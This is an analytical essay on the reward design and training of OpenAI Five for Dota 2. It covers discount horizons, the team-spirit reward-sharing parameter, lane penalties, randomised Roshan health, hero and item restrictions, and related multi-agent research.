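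These figures leave out the risk that the enemy recovers. After the zero-sum correction, a win is worth +5 and a loss −5, so if waiting raised the chance of losing by five percentage points, it would lower the team's expected reward by another 0.5. A team playing an equally skilled copy of itself could seldom wait safely. Together, the fixed win bonus and this risk probably did more to discourage stalling than any feature borrowed from potential-based shaping.

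Time weighting can preserve the theoretical guarantee, but only if the designer applies the weight to the potential itself, so that a lead loses value while the team holds it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to potentials that change over time in 2012. OpenAI instead applied the weight to each gain or loss when it happened, which also favors getting ahead early. A team that destroys a T1 tower at minute 10 gets 1.35, but is penalized only 0.81 if it loses an equivalent tower at minute 20.

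In the 2018 description, the factor applied to all rewards, including the win. The total reward of 10 for winning would have shrunk to 3.6 at minute 20 and 1.3 at minute 40, and the penalty for losing would have shrunk in proportion. This gave a team a reason to win quickly, or to hold out if it expected to lose. Shrinking every reward at a constant rate affects the choice of policy exactly as a lower γ would. Combined with the horizon of a little over seven minutes that OpenAI reported in June 2018, the factor gives an effective horizon of about five and a half minutes.

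The early agent's results fit this pattern. Berner and colleagues recall that it won in under 20 minutes when it got ahead early, and that its losses often lasted more than 45. In private matches on 9 August 2018, it beat the professional team Team Secret in 17 minutes, then lost to them twice, in 49 and 39 minutes. But this is weak evidence about the reward, because Berner and colleagues attribute the pattern to the agent's early preference for large fights, and a losing team has good reason to hold out under any reward if a comeback is possible.

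OpenAI has not explained why the 2019 version exempted the win from the factor.

### How far ahead the agent looked

A fixed win bonus has little influence if the agent discounts it heavily. A reward t seconds in the future counts for about e^(−t/H) of its full value, where the horizon H grows as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Over the main training run, OpenAI raised H from 60 seconds to 840. The table shows how this changes the discounted value of distant rewards, including a win bonus of 5 that is fifteen minutes away.

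| Horizon | Weight of a reward ten minutes away | Present value of a win fifteen minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.005% | Almost 0 |
| 180 seconds | 4% | 0.03 |
| 360 seconds | 19% | 0.41 |
| 840 seconds | 49% | 1.7 |

Suppose a team is at minute 30 of a game it will win at minute 45. With a horizon of 180 seconds, the coming win is worth less than a single last hit, which earns a reward of about 0.09 at that stage. With a horizon of 840 seconds, the win is worth more than taking a T3 tower immediately, which earns 0.97. At short horizons, then, the agent was learning almost entirely from gold, fights and towers, and the result of the game influenced most of its decisions only at longer horizons.

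These horizons were unusually long for the time. In 2018 OpenAI compared half-lives, the delay after which a reward loses half its value. The half-life OpenAI used had grown from 46 seconds to five minutes, compared with at most half a second in the paper that introduced PPO and 4.4 seconds in the paper on Rainbow, another reinforcement learning algorithm. OpenAI's researchers had shared the general belief that such long horizons would need fundamentally new methods.

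To test the effect of the horizon's length, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and resumed its training at several horizons. One copy stayed at 180 seconds for comparison. They started from a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead. Agents trained with longer horizons won more often against the original, up to the longest horizon tried, which was between 6 and 12 minutes, but the gains shrank toward the top of the range.

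Berner and colleagues conclude that their training method could assign credit correctly over 6 to 12 minutes. Their result is persuasive in one respect, because they measured games won rather than shaped reward. But a longer horizon lets the agent learn plans that take longer to produce results, and it also changes the agent's objective by giving the win more weight and shrinking the bonus for getting ahead early. The experiment can't show whether the improvement came from better planning or from a better objective.

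An agent could reach world-champion level without the longest horizon. Rerun, the second agent, started with a horizon of 180 seconds and went up to 360. OpenAI had planned to raise it further, to 840, but Rerun matched the skill of OpenAI Five first. Berner and colleagues therefore list the increase from 360 to 840 among the changes that turned out not to matter. This is consistent with the diminishing returns in their experiment, though they suspected that Rerun would have kept improving with the longer horizon.

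### Settings changed by hand

The changes to the horizon were typical of how OpenAI managed the main run. When the agent's progress seemed to stall, the team changed settings. It made many of these changes on the only full-scale agent it had, keeping some and reversing others. Berner and colleagues do not claim that the resulting values were the best.

The team gives its own example of doing this badly. In the last days before The International in August 2018, it had a very good agent but doubted that the agent could beat the best humans. The team looked for risky changes that might bring a sudden improvement, and repeatedly altered the learning rate, which controls how far each training update moves the network's parameters. OpenAI Five lost both of its matches at the event. The team later called this kind of frantic searching "designing skyscrapers".

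Berner and colleagues include the episode in a section on bloopers and conclude that human intuition, especially under time pressure, is a poor way to choose such settings. They do not claim that the changes caused the defeats, and they had expected the agent to fall short anyway. For Rerun they reduced the learning rate only once, from 0.00005 to 0.000005, after about six weeks.

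## Team spirit: sharing reward among the five heroes

During training, OpenAI also adjusted how much the five heroes shared their rewards. It called this setting team spirit and wrote it as τ, a number from 0 to 1.

All five copies of the network act at every step, so when an enemy hero dies, the training algorithm has to credit the right hero as well as the right actions. If each hero gets only the reward it earned, the signal is fairly clear, but a hero gains little by leaving a creep to a teammate who needs the gold more, or by dying so that a teammate can escape. If each hero gets the team's average instead, it can gain from such sacrifices. But a hero that walks in circles while a teammate makes a kill then gets the same reward as that teammate, and training makes walking in circles slightly more likely until enough other games cancel the effect.

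Berner and colleagues describe this as another dimension of the credit assignment problem. They warn that intermediate rewards, which are meant to make credit assignment easier, can make it harder if an agent receives them for a teammate's good action.

In June 2018 OpenAI wrote that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel between them and that team spirit controlled their teamwork. In the final version, the five copies of the network received nearly identical information about the game. The network pooled a quarter of the processed input across the copies so that each could respond to the few inputs that differed. Each copy still had its own memory and chose its own actions.

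### The formula

If hero i earns a reward of ρᵢ and the average over its team is mean(ρ), the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τ · mean(ρ).

If one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, the average is 0.2. At τ = 0.3, the hero receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The table gives the same calculation for other values of τ. The last column shows how much the teammates must gain in total before a hero benefits from giving up a reward of 1.

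| τ | The hero that earns 1 receives | Each teammate receives | Teammates' total gain that repays a sacrifice of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

A last hit is worth about 0.4 in total reward. At τ = 0.3, a hero that leaves one to a teammate earns more reward than by taking it only if the team later gains more than about 5 as a result. At τ = 1, the team only has to gain more than 0.4.

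The formula moves reward between teammates without changing the team's total. The enemy average that OpenAI subtracts from each hero's reward is therefore the same at every τ, and the ten heroes' rewards still add up to zero.

Berner and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they describe τ = 0 as "every hero for themselves", because every hero gets the full reward for a tower whatever the value of τ. Subtracting the enemy team's average reward also gives a hero some reason to protect its teammates. If a hero prevents a kill that would have earned an enemy 1.5, it keeps the enemy average 0.3 lower, so it is 0.3 better off even at τ = 0.

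### Why team rewards came to weigh more

Raising τ also changed the relative value of solo and team rewards on OpenAI's list. At τ = 1, rewards are averaged across the five heroes. A solo reward goes to one hero, so each hero ends up with a fifth of it. A team reward goes to all five in full, so averaging doesn't change it. A team reward is therefore worth five times as much to each hero as a solo reward with the same weight.

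For example, a hero that earns 1,000 gold gets a reward of 6 at τ = 0, 4.56 at τ = 0.3, 2.16 at τ = 0.8 and 1.2 at τ = 1. The reward for a T1 tower is 2.25 at every value of τ. A hero choosing between collecting gold alone and helping to destroy a tower would thus have more reason to choose the gold early in training and the tower later, although OpenAI never changed the weight of either.

The same applies to the win bonus, so team spirit helped tie the reward to winning, but only where one hero's income competed with something the whole team wanted. If all five heroes earn 1,000 gold each, the average equals what each earned, and every hero gets a reward of 6 at any τ. Team spirit would therefore not have stopped a team from farming together instead of finishing the game.

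### The cost in noise

OpenAI ultimately wanted τ = 1, because the team wins or loses together. It started training with a lower value because less sharing reduces the variance of the early training updates, according to Berner and colleagues. Each hero then gets a clearer reward for learning to fight well individually.

*Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a general version of this point, finding that the variance of the update grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, so training needs more updates to learn the same thing.

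In a simple model, the five heroes' rewards fluctuate independently and by equal amounts. At τ = 1, a hero's own action moves its reward only a fifth as much as at τ = 0, while averaging shrinks the random fluctuations only to about 45% of their former size. The number of games needed to detect the action's effect grows with the square of the ratio of noise to signal, so five times as many games are needed at τ = 1.

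Under the same assumptions, τ = 0.3 requires only about 2% more games than τ = 0, τ = 0.5 about 11% more, and τ = 0.8 about 80% more. Most of the increase comes near the top of the range. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real heroes' rewards aren't independent, and teammates in the same fight tend to gain and lose together. Still, they suggest that moderate sharing adds little to the number of games needed.

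### Four different schedules

OpenAI raised τ during training, but its accounts give different values.

| Account | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of June 2018 | 0 | 1 |
| Description of the reward, 2018 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 2019 report, OpenAI Five | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2019 report, Rerun | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The June announcement describes the system as it stood on 6 June 2018, and the training run that led to the win over OG began on 30 June, so the announcement doesn't contradict the 2019 figures. The two 2018 accounts are harder to reconcile, though the announcement may have rounded the numbers or described the range of possible settings. The difference at the upper end hardly matters: at τ = 0.97, a hero that earns a reward of 1 receives 0.22 and each teammate receives 0.19.

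Early on, OpenAI also tried drawing τ at random for each game from a list of four values and giving the chosen value to the network as an input. The team hoped that mixing selfish and selfless games would encourage the agent to explore different styles of play. It soon decided that this wasn't helping and fixed the input at one value, which left the 128 unused parameters that a team member later replaced with zeros.

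OpenAI began raising Rerun's τ from 0.3 to 0.8 after 13 days, when the agent had a TrueSkill rating of 210, and spread the change over a day or two. OpenAI planned to raise it further, to 1, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's level first. Rerun ended up stronger than OpenAI Five, although each of its heroes still valued its own gold more than twice as highly as a teammate's. Complete sharing was evidently not necessary to play at that level. This doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1, because the two runs differed in many other ways.

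The effect of team spirit is also hard to see in how the agents played. After watching the June 2018 version, the commentator Blitz said it felt like "five selfless players", and OpenAI noted that it gave unusually large amounts of early gold and experience to support heroes, who normally get them last. Later versions concentrated resources in their strongest heroes, as human teams do. Complete sharing is compatible with both patterns. Under it, a hero's immediate reward from a last hit is the same whichever teammate gets the gold, and the agent has to learn from later results who makes the best use of it.

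### OpenAI's test of team spirit

Berner and colleagues tested several values of τ in an ablation. Like their other ablations, it was small and covered only early training. They trained agents on the normal game for about a week, with batches an eighth the size of Rerun's, and compared how many rounds of training each agent needed to first reach a given TrueSkill rating. The baseline was τ = 0.3.

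The agent with individual rewards (τ = 0) learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, which is above the rating of OpenAI's hand-written bot, about 105. At ratings of 150 and 175, the agent with some reward sharing (τ = 0.5) was ahead.

This supports the decision to start τ low and increase it, but not any particular schedule. The team did not have the resources to repeat each experiment, and when it ran the standard setting four times, the ratings differed by about 2 points. The experiment also ended well below the rating of 254 that OpenAI Five had reached when it beat OG. In Rerun, OpenAI did not start raising τ until the rating reached 210, so the whole increase took place outside the range of the experiment.

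Berner and colleagues hypothesize that τ = 1 is best late in training, because complete sharing optimizes "the actual reward signal of interest". This is a reasonable argument for preferring the team's reward to a hero's own. But the team's reward is still shaped, with rewards for gold and towers, so τ = 1 doesn't make the heroes optimize for winning itself.

### The Divine Rapier

An unexpected problem involving the Divine Rapier during the work on Rerun gave OpenAI another reason to think team spirit mattered. The Rapier is an item that greatly increases a hero's damage, but it falls to the ground when its owner dies, and any hero from either team can then pick it up. Dot Esports lists its price as 6,200 gold and its bonus as 330 damage, though Valve often changes such figures. Professional players buy it in desperate situations.

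OpenAI made the Rapier available to OpenAI Five on 28 November 2018, five months into its training, and noticed no ill effects. Rerun trained with the final set of items from the start. When its heroes began to use Rapiers, its reward and TrueSkill rating fell, which Berner and colleagues call a negative feedback loop. When the team repeated the experiment without letting the heroes buy Rapiers, the rating continued to improve.

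The proposed explanation is tentative. OpenAI Five had reached τ = 1 by the time it got the Rapier, whereas Rerun started at 0.3. Because the Rapier is so valuable and can change hands, it may make a game's rewards much more variable. If so, the network may fail to learn a reliable estimate of the reward to expect from a position, which training depends on.

The formula shows how sharing could help. If a hero drops the Rapier and a teammate picks it up and makes the kills the first hero would have made, every hero on the team receives the same reward as before at τ = 1. At τ = 0.3, the first hero's share of the reward for those kills falls from 76% to 6%. Even complete sharing doesn't help in the more damaging case, when an enemy picks up the Rapier.

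Another, simpler explanation is that OpenAI Five had been training for months when it first got the Rapier and may have been skilled enough to cope with it at any τ. OpenAI could have distinguished between the two explanations by giving a beginner the Rapier at τ = 1, or a skilled agent the Rapier at τ = 0.3, but Berner and colleagues report neither experiment. Scripts chose which items to buy, so the agent couldn't protect itself by learning not to buy Rapiers.

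Whatever the cause, this was not specification gaming, because Rerun's reward and skill fell together. The difficulty was in learning from the reward.

### Later research on sharing rewards

More recent experiments have compared degrees of sharing directly, in much smaller games. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on nine games in which each agent's own interest conflicts with the group's. Each agent kept part of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others, which is equivalent to OpenAI's formula. They measured sharing as the ratio of what an agent gains from a co-player's reward to what it gains from an equal reward of its own, from 0 (no sharing) to 1 (complete sharing). In a team of five, a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to τ of about 0.83.

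All nine games needed some sharing for a good result, but the best amount varied. The table shows the average total reward in three of them.

| Game | No sharing | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Complete sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Clean Up, agents earn reward by collecting apples, but apples only grow if someone cleans a nearby river. Without reward sharing, the agents earned nothing. With complete sharing, they earned little more than half of what they earned at a sharing ratio of 0.5, although results at the intermediate ratios varied widely between runs. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes credit assignment easier. They also mention the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent shares in the reward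 from others' work without contributing. In Gift Refinement, where agents profit by giving tokens to each other, any reduction in sharing lowered the reward they earned.

Complete sharing had the highest average in five of the nine games, and a ratio of 0.5 in the other four, often by small margins. So τ = 1 isn't necessarily best, even though the team's total is what matters. But Guo and colleagues held the ratio constant during training, so their results don't show whether an agent would do better if it started with less sharing and moved to complete sharing later.

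Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, increased reward sharing during training, as OpenAI did. They first trained selfish agents, then raised sharing in steps, partly to keep the agents from forgetting what they had learned when the reward changed. They wanted to find the least sharing that produces full cooperation. In one game with seven agents, the total reward was 295 when agents valued their own reward three times as much as a co-player's, and 540 when they valued it two and a half times as much. More sharing brought no further improvement. If Dota 2 had a similar threshold, Rerun's team spirit of 0.8 could have been past it, but nobody has measured one.

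Some recent systems share reward completely from the start. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine language-model agents that all run on the same network, as OpenAI Five's heroes did. Every agent's actions received the same credit, based on the team's result, with no estimate of individual contributions. The teams' average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during this training. *s³* (2026) also gives every team member the same credit and reduces the noise by comparing separate teams that work on the same problem.

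Zarov and colleagues show that complete sharing can work, but they didn't test it against individual credit. Their agents also began with a trained language model's abilities, while OpenAI Five learned from scratch. OpenAI found individual rewards most useful early in training.

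## Penalties and randomised games that steered exploration

Because an agent learns only from what it tries, OpenAI's reward could distinguish good games from bad ones the agents had played, but it gave no information about strategies they had never used. OpenAI therefore also had to manage exploration, in which an agent tries actions other than those it currently prefers. It did this partly by penalising heroes that left certain parts of the map and partly by changing the training games at random.

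### How an agent gets stuck

As an agent gets better at its current strategy, the network's estimate of future reward rises. A clumsy first attempt at another strategy then earns less than this estimate, even if that strategy would be better with practice, so training makes the agent less likely to try it again. The agent can end up with a strategy that is better than any small variation of it but worse than a very different one. Berner and colleagues call this a local minimum.

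When OpenAI gave the agent control of actions that scripts had handled before, it sometimes quickly learned never to use a new action, and so missed the few situations where that action would have helped. Self-play may not correct such a habit, because the opponent is a copy of the agent and probably has the same habit.

The standard remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying unpredictable. Entropy is

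S = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the probability of each available action. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and highest if all actions are equally likely. OpenAI added c × S to the objective, with c = 0.01 at the start of training. In a small ablation, 0.01 worked best. Agents with a lower value explored less and did worse, though even an agent with no bonus learned something. Agents with a higher value did much worse because they acted too randomly. In Rerun, OpenAI began lowering c to 0.001 after 33 days, when the agent's rating was already 245.

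An entropy bonus encourages variety in single actions, but many useful behaviours in Dota 2 require a long series of consistent actions. OpenAI Five made 7.5 decisions per second, so a 20-second walk to another lane took 150 decisions. If a hero had a 90% chance of continuing the walk at each decision, it would arrive without interruption about once in seven million attempts. Even then, the walk would be reinforced only if the hero did something useful after arriving.

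### Five heroes in one lane

While working on the five-hero game, the OpenAI team noticed that all five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane and fight anyone who came. This earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because creeps in the other two lanes were dying without giving the team any gold.

The agents might have stayed grouped together because a hero that left earned nothing while it walked, and its four teammates had to fight without it. To benefit from the empty lanes, the heroes had to spread out, collect gold safely and later use the better items to win fights, so the agents would not have discovered the benefit from a single hero wandering off at random.

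To fix this, OpenAI assigned each hero to a random subset of the three lanes at the start of every training game. A hero outside its assigned lanes lost 0.15 in reward per second. Three seconds in the wrong lane took away slightly more than the 0.4 a hero got for a last hit, and a minute took away 9, the reward for 1,500 gold (all before the later corrections). OpenAI's 2018 reward table gives this penalty as −0.02, without a unit. At 7.5 decisions per second, −0.02 per decision is exactly −0.15 per second, so the penalty probably never changed and the two published tables use different units.

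In June 2018, OpenAI explained that the penalty ended partway through the game, at a randomly chosen time, after which the heroes could go anywhere without penalty. Each hero's lane assignment was also an input to the network, so the agent could learn to behave differently under different assignments. In matches, OpenAI assigned every hero to all three lanes, so no hero could be in the wrong one.

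This makes the lane penalty unlike the other rewards on OpenAI's list. Dota players don't consider changing lanes bad in itself, and good teams do it constantly. The penalty was meant to give the agents experience of spreading out in many different arrangements, without OpenAI having to decide which was best. When all three lanes were allowed, the penalty was always zero, so in principle it did not change the agent's goal in a real match. Habits learned under the penalty could still carry over, since the same network played under every assignment.

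If so, they were not strong. The June 2018 system had learned to push with all five heroes together, which OpenAI counted among the system's high-level strategies, and the final version moved heroes around the map much more often than human teams do. Grouping up was a good strategy at the right moment, but the early agents did it all the time.

### Whether the lane penalty was needed

Berner and colleagues later trained an agent without lane assignments and compared it with one that had them. They found that the assignments "provided little benefit" and concluded that they may not have been necessary.

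The ablation covered only early training, and both OpenAI Five and Rerun trained with lane assignments, so nobody has shown that an agent can reach champion level without them. But a habit as crude as abandoning two lanes should do the most harm early in training. It should also have lowered the agent's rating, because most of the reference opponents were earlier versions of OpenAI Five that had practiced spreading out, and a team with this habit would probably have lost to them more often.

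Berner and colleagues don't explain why the team saw a serious problem in 2018 that hardly mattered in the ablation. Many things had changed in between, as a comparison with the system OpenAI announced in June 2018 shows.

| | June 2018 system | Lane ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Rising from 67 seconds to just over 7 minutes | 180 seconds |
| Couriers | One per hero, invulnerable | One per team, vulnerable |
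| Heroes | The same five on both sides | Random teams from a pool of 17 |
| Units in the network's memory layer | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| GPUs computing the training updates | 256 | 64 |

The horizon is a plausible cause. A reward three minutes away counts for about 7% of its value with a horizon of 67 seconds, and 37% with a horizon of 180 seconds. Early in training in 2018, an agent would have given little weight to the gold it was losing in the other lanes.

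After The International in August 2018, OpenAI wrote that the extra couriers had led the system to develop its style of constant attack. The couriers kept delivering healing items, so the heroes could stay and fight when they would normally have had to retreat. This would have made a group of five in one lane stronger than it is in the ordinary game. Random teams may also have helped exploration, since Berner and colleagues suspect that varying the heroes keeps agents from settling on one strategy too early.

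More computing power is a less likely explanation. Irpan (2018), commenting on the June announcement, described exploration as a really hard problem and wrote that practitioners can either pursue risky research on it or "just throw more GPUs at it". Results like OpenAI's were moving him toward the second option. The second option may well describe the project as a whole, but the ablation used a quarter as many GPUs for its updates as the June system, and its agent still managed without lane assignments.

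The 2018 agents might also have stopped grouping with more training, even without the penalty. Adding it was still reasonable, because the team had a clear diagnosis and an easy remedy, and didn't have time to test whether the problem would go away on its own. There was then little reason to remove the penalty, and it stayed on the list of rewards for the champion system whether or not it had any effect. Other items may have stayed on the list for the same reason.

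### Creep blocking

OpenAI had a similar experience with creep blocking, the opening trick that the 1v1 bot had a separate reward for. A player who slows down their own creeps can fight closer to their own tower, where it is safer. To do this well, the player has to keep moving from side to side as the creeps try to get past. Berner and colleagues single out long, specific sequences like this as hard to discover, because almost any deviation spoils the result before the agent has seen its benefit.

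OpenAI got around this by training a separate model with its own reward, and was still improving that model during The International in 2017. Updating it between the matches against the professionals Arteezy and Sumail raised the bot's TrueSkill by one point, on the older scale where the best 1v1 bot reached 90. Further training of the bot before the Sumail match added two points.

OpenAI found by accident that a two-against-two model could learn creep blocking without this reward, and listed the result among its surprising findings. A team member had left the model training while he went on vacation, to see how much it would improve. This is an anecdote about one run in a different format, and OpenAI didn't report how long the model took to learn creep blocking or how well it blocked. The separate reward may still have been the faster method in 2017, with a main-stage match approaching.

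In the same week in 2017, more self-play again fixed a problem without a lasting manual change. Two days before the Dendi match, the newest version of the bot was losing a lot of health in the first wave of creeps. The team considered going back to an older version, but then noticed that the rest of its play was excellent. The bot was baiting its opponents, which in training were copies of itself, into attacking too aggressively. With further self-play, it learned to counter the bait. Until then, because Arteezy was due that afternoon, the team used Monday's bot for the first wave and the new one for everything after it, finishing the work 20 minutes before he arrived.

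### Making Roshan easier to kill

Roshan, whom OpenAI added to the game in the summer of 2018, was an especially clear example of the exploration problem. Early in training, any hero that went near him died. By the time the agents were strong enough to beat him, they had already learned to stay away, so they never discovered that they could win.

OpenAI solved this by setting Roshan's health in each training game to a random value between zero and the full amount. Suppose a team can take off only a fifth of his full health before it has to retreat. It will never kill him in the normal game, but if every level of health is equally likely, it will kill him in a fifth of its training games, which is often enough to learn that he is worth attacking. As the team gets stronger, it can kill him at higher levels of health, and eventually at full health. OpenAI didn't have to change the reward.

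Synced's *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018), a feature that draws on interviews with the team, reports that the fix made the agents preoccupied with Roshan, whom they had previously avoided. They wasted time monitoring his health and tried to kill him whenever they saw a chance. The Register (2018) reported that they lingered outside his lair at The International.

This behavior made sense in the training games, where the agents might find Roshan nearly dead. In a real match he always starts at full health, so most visits were wasted. The agents were acting on an expectation learned in training rather than exploiting the reward, since they earned nothing by waiting there. OpenAI could reduce this risk by showing the network how it had altered the game, as it did with lane assignments, and the final version's inputs include the change to Roshan's health. Berner and colleagues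 don't say whether the August 2018 version had that input. In October 2018 OpenAI also added an input for the time of Roshan's next appearance, which may have given the agents less reason to check on him.

Berner and colleagues report no experiment without Roshan's random health, so it is unknown whether the agents would eventually have learned to fight him anyway, as they might have learned to leave the single lane.

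### Varying the heroes to prepare for humans

OpenAI had first used randomization in March 2017, for a different reason. Its earliest agent controlled Drow Ranger, a hero who attacks from a distance, in a small exercise on a circular island. To kill its opponent without dying, the agent had to shoot and back away before the opponent could strike, a tactic Dota players call kiting. In training, the opponent was a hero that followed fixed, hand-written rules.

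The agent learned to beat scripted opponents but struggled against people. Jonathan Raiman, a researcher on the team, told Synced that humans moved along different paths from those the agent had learned to predict. The team responded by varying the heroes' health, speed and starting level in training, and by sometimes briefly preventing a hero from walking. The agent then began to beat humans regularly in games without these variations.

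A likely reason is that the agent could no longer rely on one memorized chase. If the opponent's speed differs from game to game, the agent has to watch where the opponent is and adjust. A hero that suddenly can't move also forces both sides to handle positions they wouldn't normally reach.

Later in 2017, one test player was consistently beating the 1v1 bot. The team increased the randomization, and he started to lose. OpenAI doesn't identify him, but he may have been the tester who said on 8 May that he was improving faster than the bot, and who was losing to it by early June.

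Both episodes compare results before and after a change, and the second is the weaker evidence. The 1v1 bot was improving quickly throughout that summer, and OpenAI also credits its progress to new features, better algorithms and larger scale, so the tester might have started losing anyway. The March result is more convincing because the failure was specific. The agent could already beat scripted opponents, and the change addressed what made humans different from them. OpenAI's robotics team was using a similar method at the time, varying its simulations so that what a robot learned there would also work on physical hardware.

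OpenAI Five inherited these variations from the 1v1 bot. In the final version, heroes began each training game with random changes to their level, gold, armor, movement speed, healing rate and several other attributes. OpenAI also varied the teams and item builds. This randomisation could not prepare an agent for something the team had not thought to vary. Pajkatt's early magic wand, for example, was missing from the few dozen item builds in the 1v1 bot's training games.

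## Restricted heroes and items, and decisions left to scripts

OpenAI varied its training games at random, but always within a restricted version of Dota 2. It removed heroes, items and rules, restored many of them over the following months, and left some decisions to hand-written scripts until the end of the project.

### The restrictions, match by match

In June 2018, when OpenAI Five had started to beat amateur teams, OpenAI published the full list of restrictions:

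- Both teams played the same five heroes: Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden and Lich. Players call this a mirror match.
- Nobody could place wards or fight Roshan.
- Nobody could use items that make a hero invisible.
- Nobody could use summons or illusions, which are extra units that fight for a hero.
- Nobody could use Scan, which checks part of the map for hidden enemies.
- Six items were off limits: Divine Rapier, Bottle, Quelling Blade, Boots of Travel, Tome of Knowledge and Infused Raindrop.
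- Each team had five invulnerable couriers, and players could not exploit them for scouting or for absorbing damage.

The table follows the rules through the major matches that Berner and colleagues list.

| Match | Heroes | Couriers | Other rules | Result for OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff and audience teams, 6 June 2018 | Mirror match | Five per team, invulnerable | All the restrictions above | Won 4 |
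| Benchmark, 5 August 2018 | 18 to choose from | Five per team, invulnerable | Wards, Roshan and invisibility allowed | Won 2, lost 1 |
| Team Secret, 9 August 2018 | Each side picked its own | Several per team | No other change listed | Won 1, lost 2 |
| The International, 22–23 August 2018 | Line-ups set by a third party | One per team, mortal | No other change listed | Lost 2 |
| Team Lithium, 5 October 2018 | Two games with line-ups from The International, one with a draft | One per team, mortal | No other change listed | Won 3 |
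| SG Esports, 16 January 2019 | One line-up from The International, one draft, two mirror matches | One per team, mortal | Bottle and Divine Rapier added | Won 4 |
| Alliance, 1 February 2019 | Drafts | One per team, mortal | No other change listed | Won 3 |
| OG, 13 April 2019 | 17 to choose from, out of 117 | One per team, mortal | No items that control extra units | Won 2 |

The bans on individual items are the hardest to trace. AFK Gaming listed all six as still in force for the Benchmark. Berner and colleagues say Bottle was added in October 2018 and Divine Rapier in November, but give no dates for the other four. The only limits they name for the final system are the pool of 17 heroes and the removal of Illusion Rune, Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style and Necronomicon, which let a player control several units at once.

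The pool shrank from 18 to 17 because of Lich. OpenAI removed him after version 7.20 of the game changed his abilities significantly.

Restoring a part of the game could mean changing the network too. When OpenAI introduced wards, the same part of the network chose where a hero walked and where it placed a ward. The heroes often dropped wards in the direction they seemed to be walking. OpenAI suspected that movement was taking up most of this part's capacity, so the team split it into two copies that could learn separately.

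### The couriers and the losses at The International

Of all the early rules, the five couriers had the clearest effect on how OpenAI Five played. OpenAI credited their constant deliveries of healing items with the system's "signature high-pressure playstyle". The couriers were invulnerable, so the enemy could not kill them to stop the deliveries.

The purchasing script probably helped. Until a certain time in the game, the script (at least in its final form) bought a replacement whenever a hero used up a healing item, so the policy only had to learn to use the items and keep attacking.

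OpenAI switched to a single mortal courier four or five days before the first match at The International, and then lost both matches. It had expected the change to weaken the system temporarily, but said afterwards that it did not believe the change caused the losses. It said the system needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of the remaining scripts.

Too much else had changed since the Benchmark to isolate the effect of the couriers. The opponents were much stronger, and OpenAI Five could no longer pick its own heroes. The game had moved from version 7.16 to 7.19. On the day of the courier change, OpenAI also removed some inputs that Berner and colleagues call "cheating" observations but do not describe. The team was also changing the learning rate at the same time.

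The match against Team Secret supports OpenAI's view, because the system lost two of the three games even though it still had several couriers and could still draft. Returning to the old rule would therefore not have made it reliably better than professionals. But the rule change may well have made the losses more likely, since the system had learned to attack continuously and had only a few days to adapt to much less secure supplies.

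By October, OpenAI Five had beaten Team Lithium three times under the new rule, including twice with line-ups used at The International. It had trained for several more weeks by then, and OpenAI had doubled the size of the network's memory layer. The couriers had shaped an early style of play, but the system could beat professional teams without them.

### How much a larger hero pool would cost

Berner and colleagues tested how the number of heroes affects early training. They trained agents with pools of different sizes, drawing each team's five heroes at random in every game. To compare the agents fairly, they rated all of them in games that used only the five heroes in the smallest pool.

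The agent with 80 heroes learned about 20% more slowly than the agent with 17. Berner and colleagues hypothesize that an agent with the larger pool and Rerun's full computing resources would reach a similar level with about 20% more training time, though learning at 0.8 times the speed would strictly mean 25% more. They add that the slowdown could get worse later in training.

The slowdown is surprisingly small, considering how little the 80-hero agent practiced with the heroes in the test. Any particular hero is on a given team in 29% of games with a pool of 17, but in only 6% with a pool of 80. Much of what the agent learned by playing one hero must have helped it play the others.

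That makes sense early in training, when an agent is learning to land last hits and retreat from danger. Beating professionals also takes detailed knowledge of how particular heroes interact, and there is less reason to expect that knowledge to carry over. The test does not measure how well the agent played the other 75 heroes.

OpenAI had already tried to expand the hero pool of its main agent, with less success. After The International, it spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. The agent's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI had not found out why, but suggested that the network might be too small, that the training games might need better matchmaking, or that the new heroes might need more time to catch up.

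The last of these suggestions could reconcile the two results. In the ablation, the agent learned all 80 heroes together from the start. In the main run, the agent already played 18 heroes very well when new ones were added, so it had to learn the new ones against opponents that were much better with their own heroes.

*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by researchers at Tencent, cites the 25-hero attempt as an example of "learning collapse", with unacceptably slow training and worse play. OpenAI reported slow progress, but its account does not mention worse play.

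The Tencent team, however, trained a system to play with 40 heroes in a similar game, *Honor of Kings*, with a method OpenAI had not used. The team divided the heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate agent on one fixed match-up from each group. It then trained a single network to imitate all four agents, and continued training that network on random line-ups. The final network won 95.2% of 42 matches against professionals.

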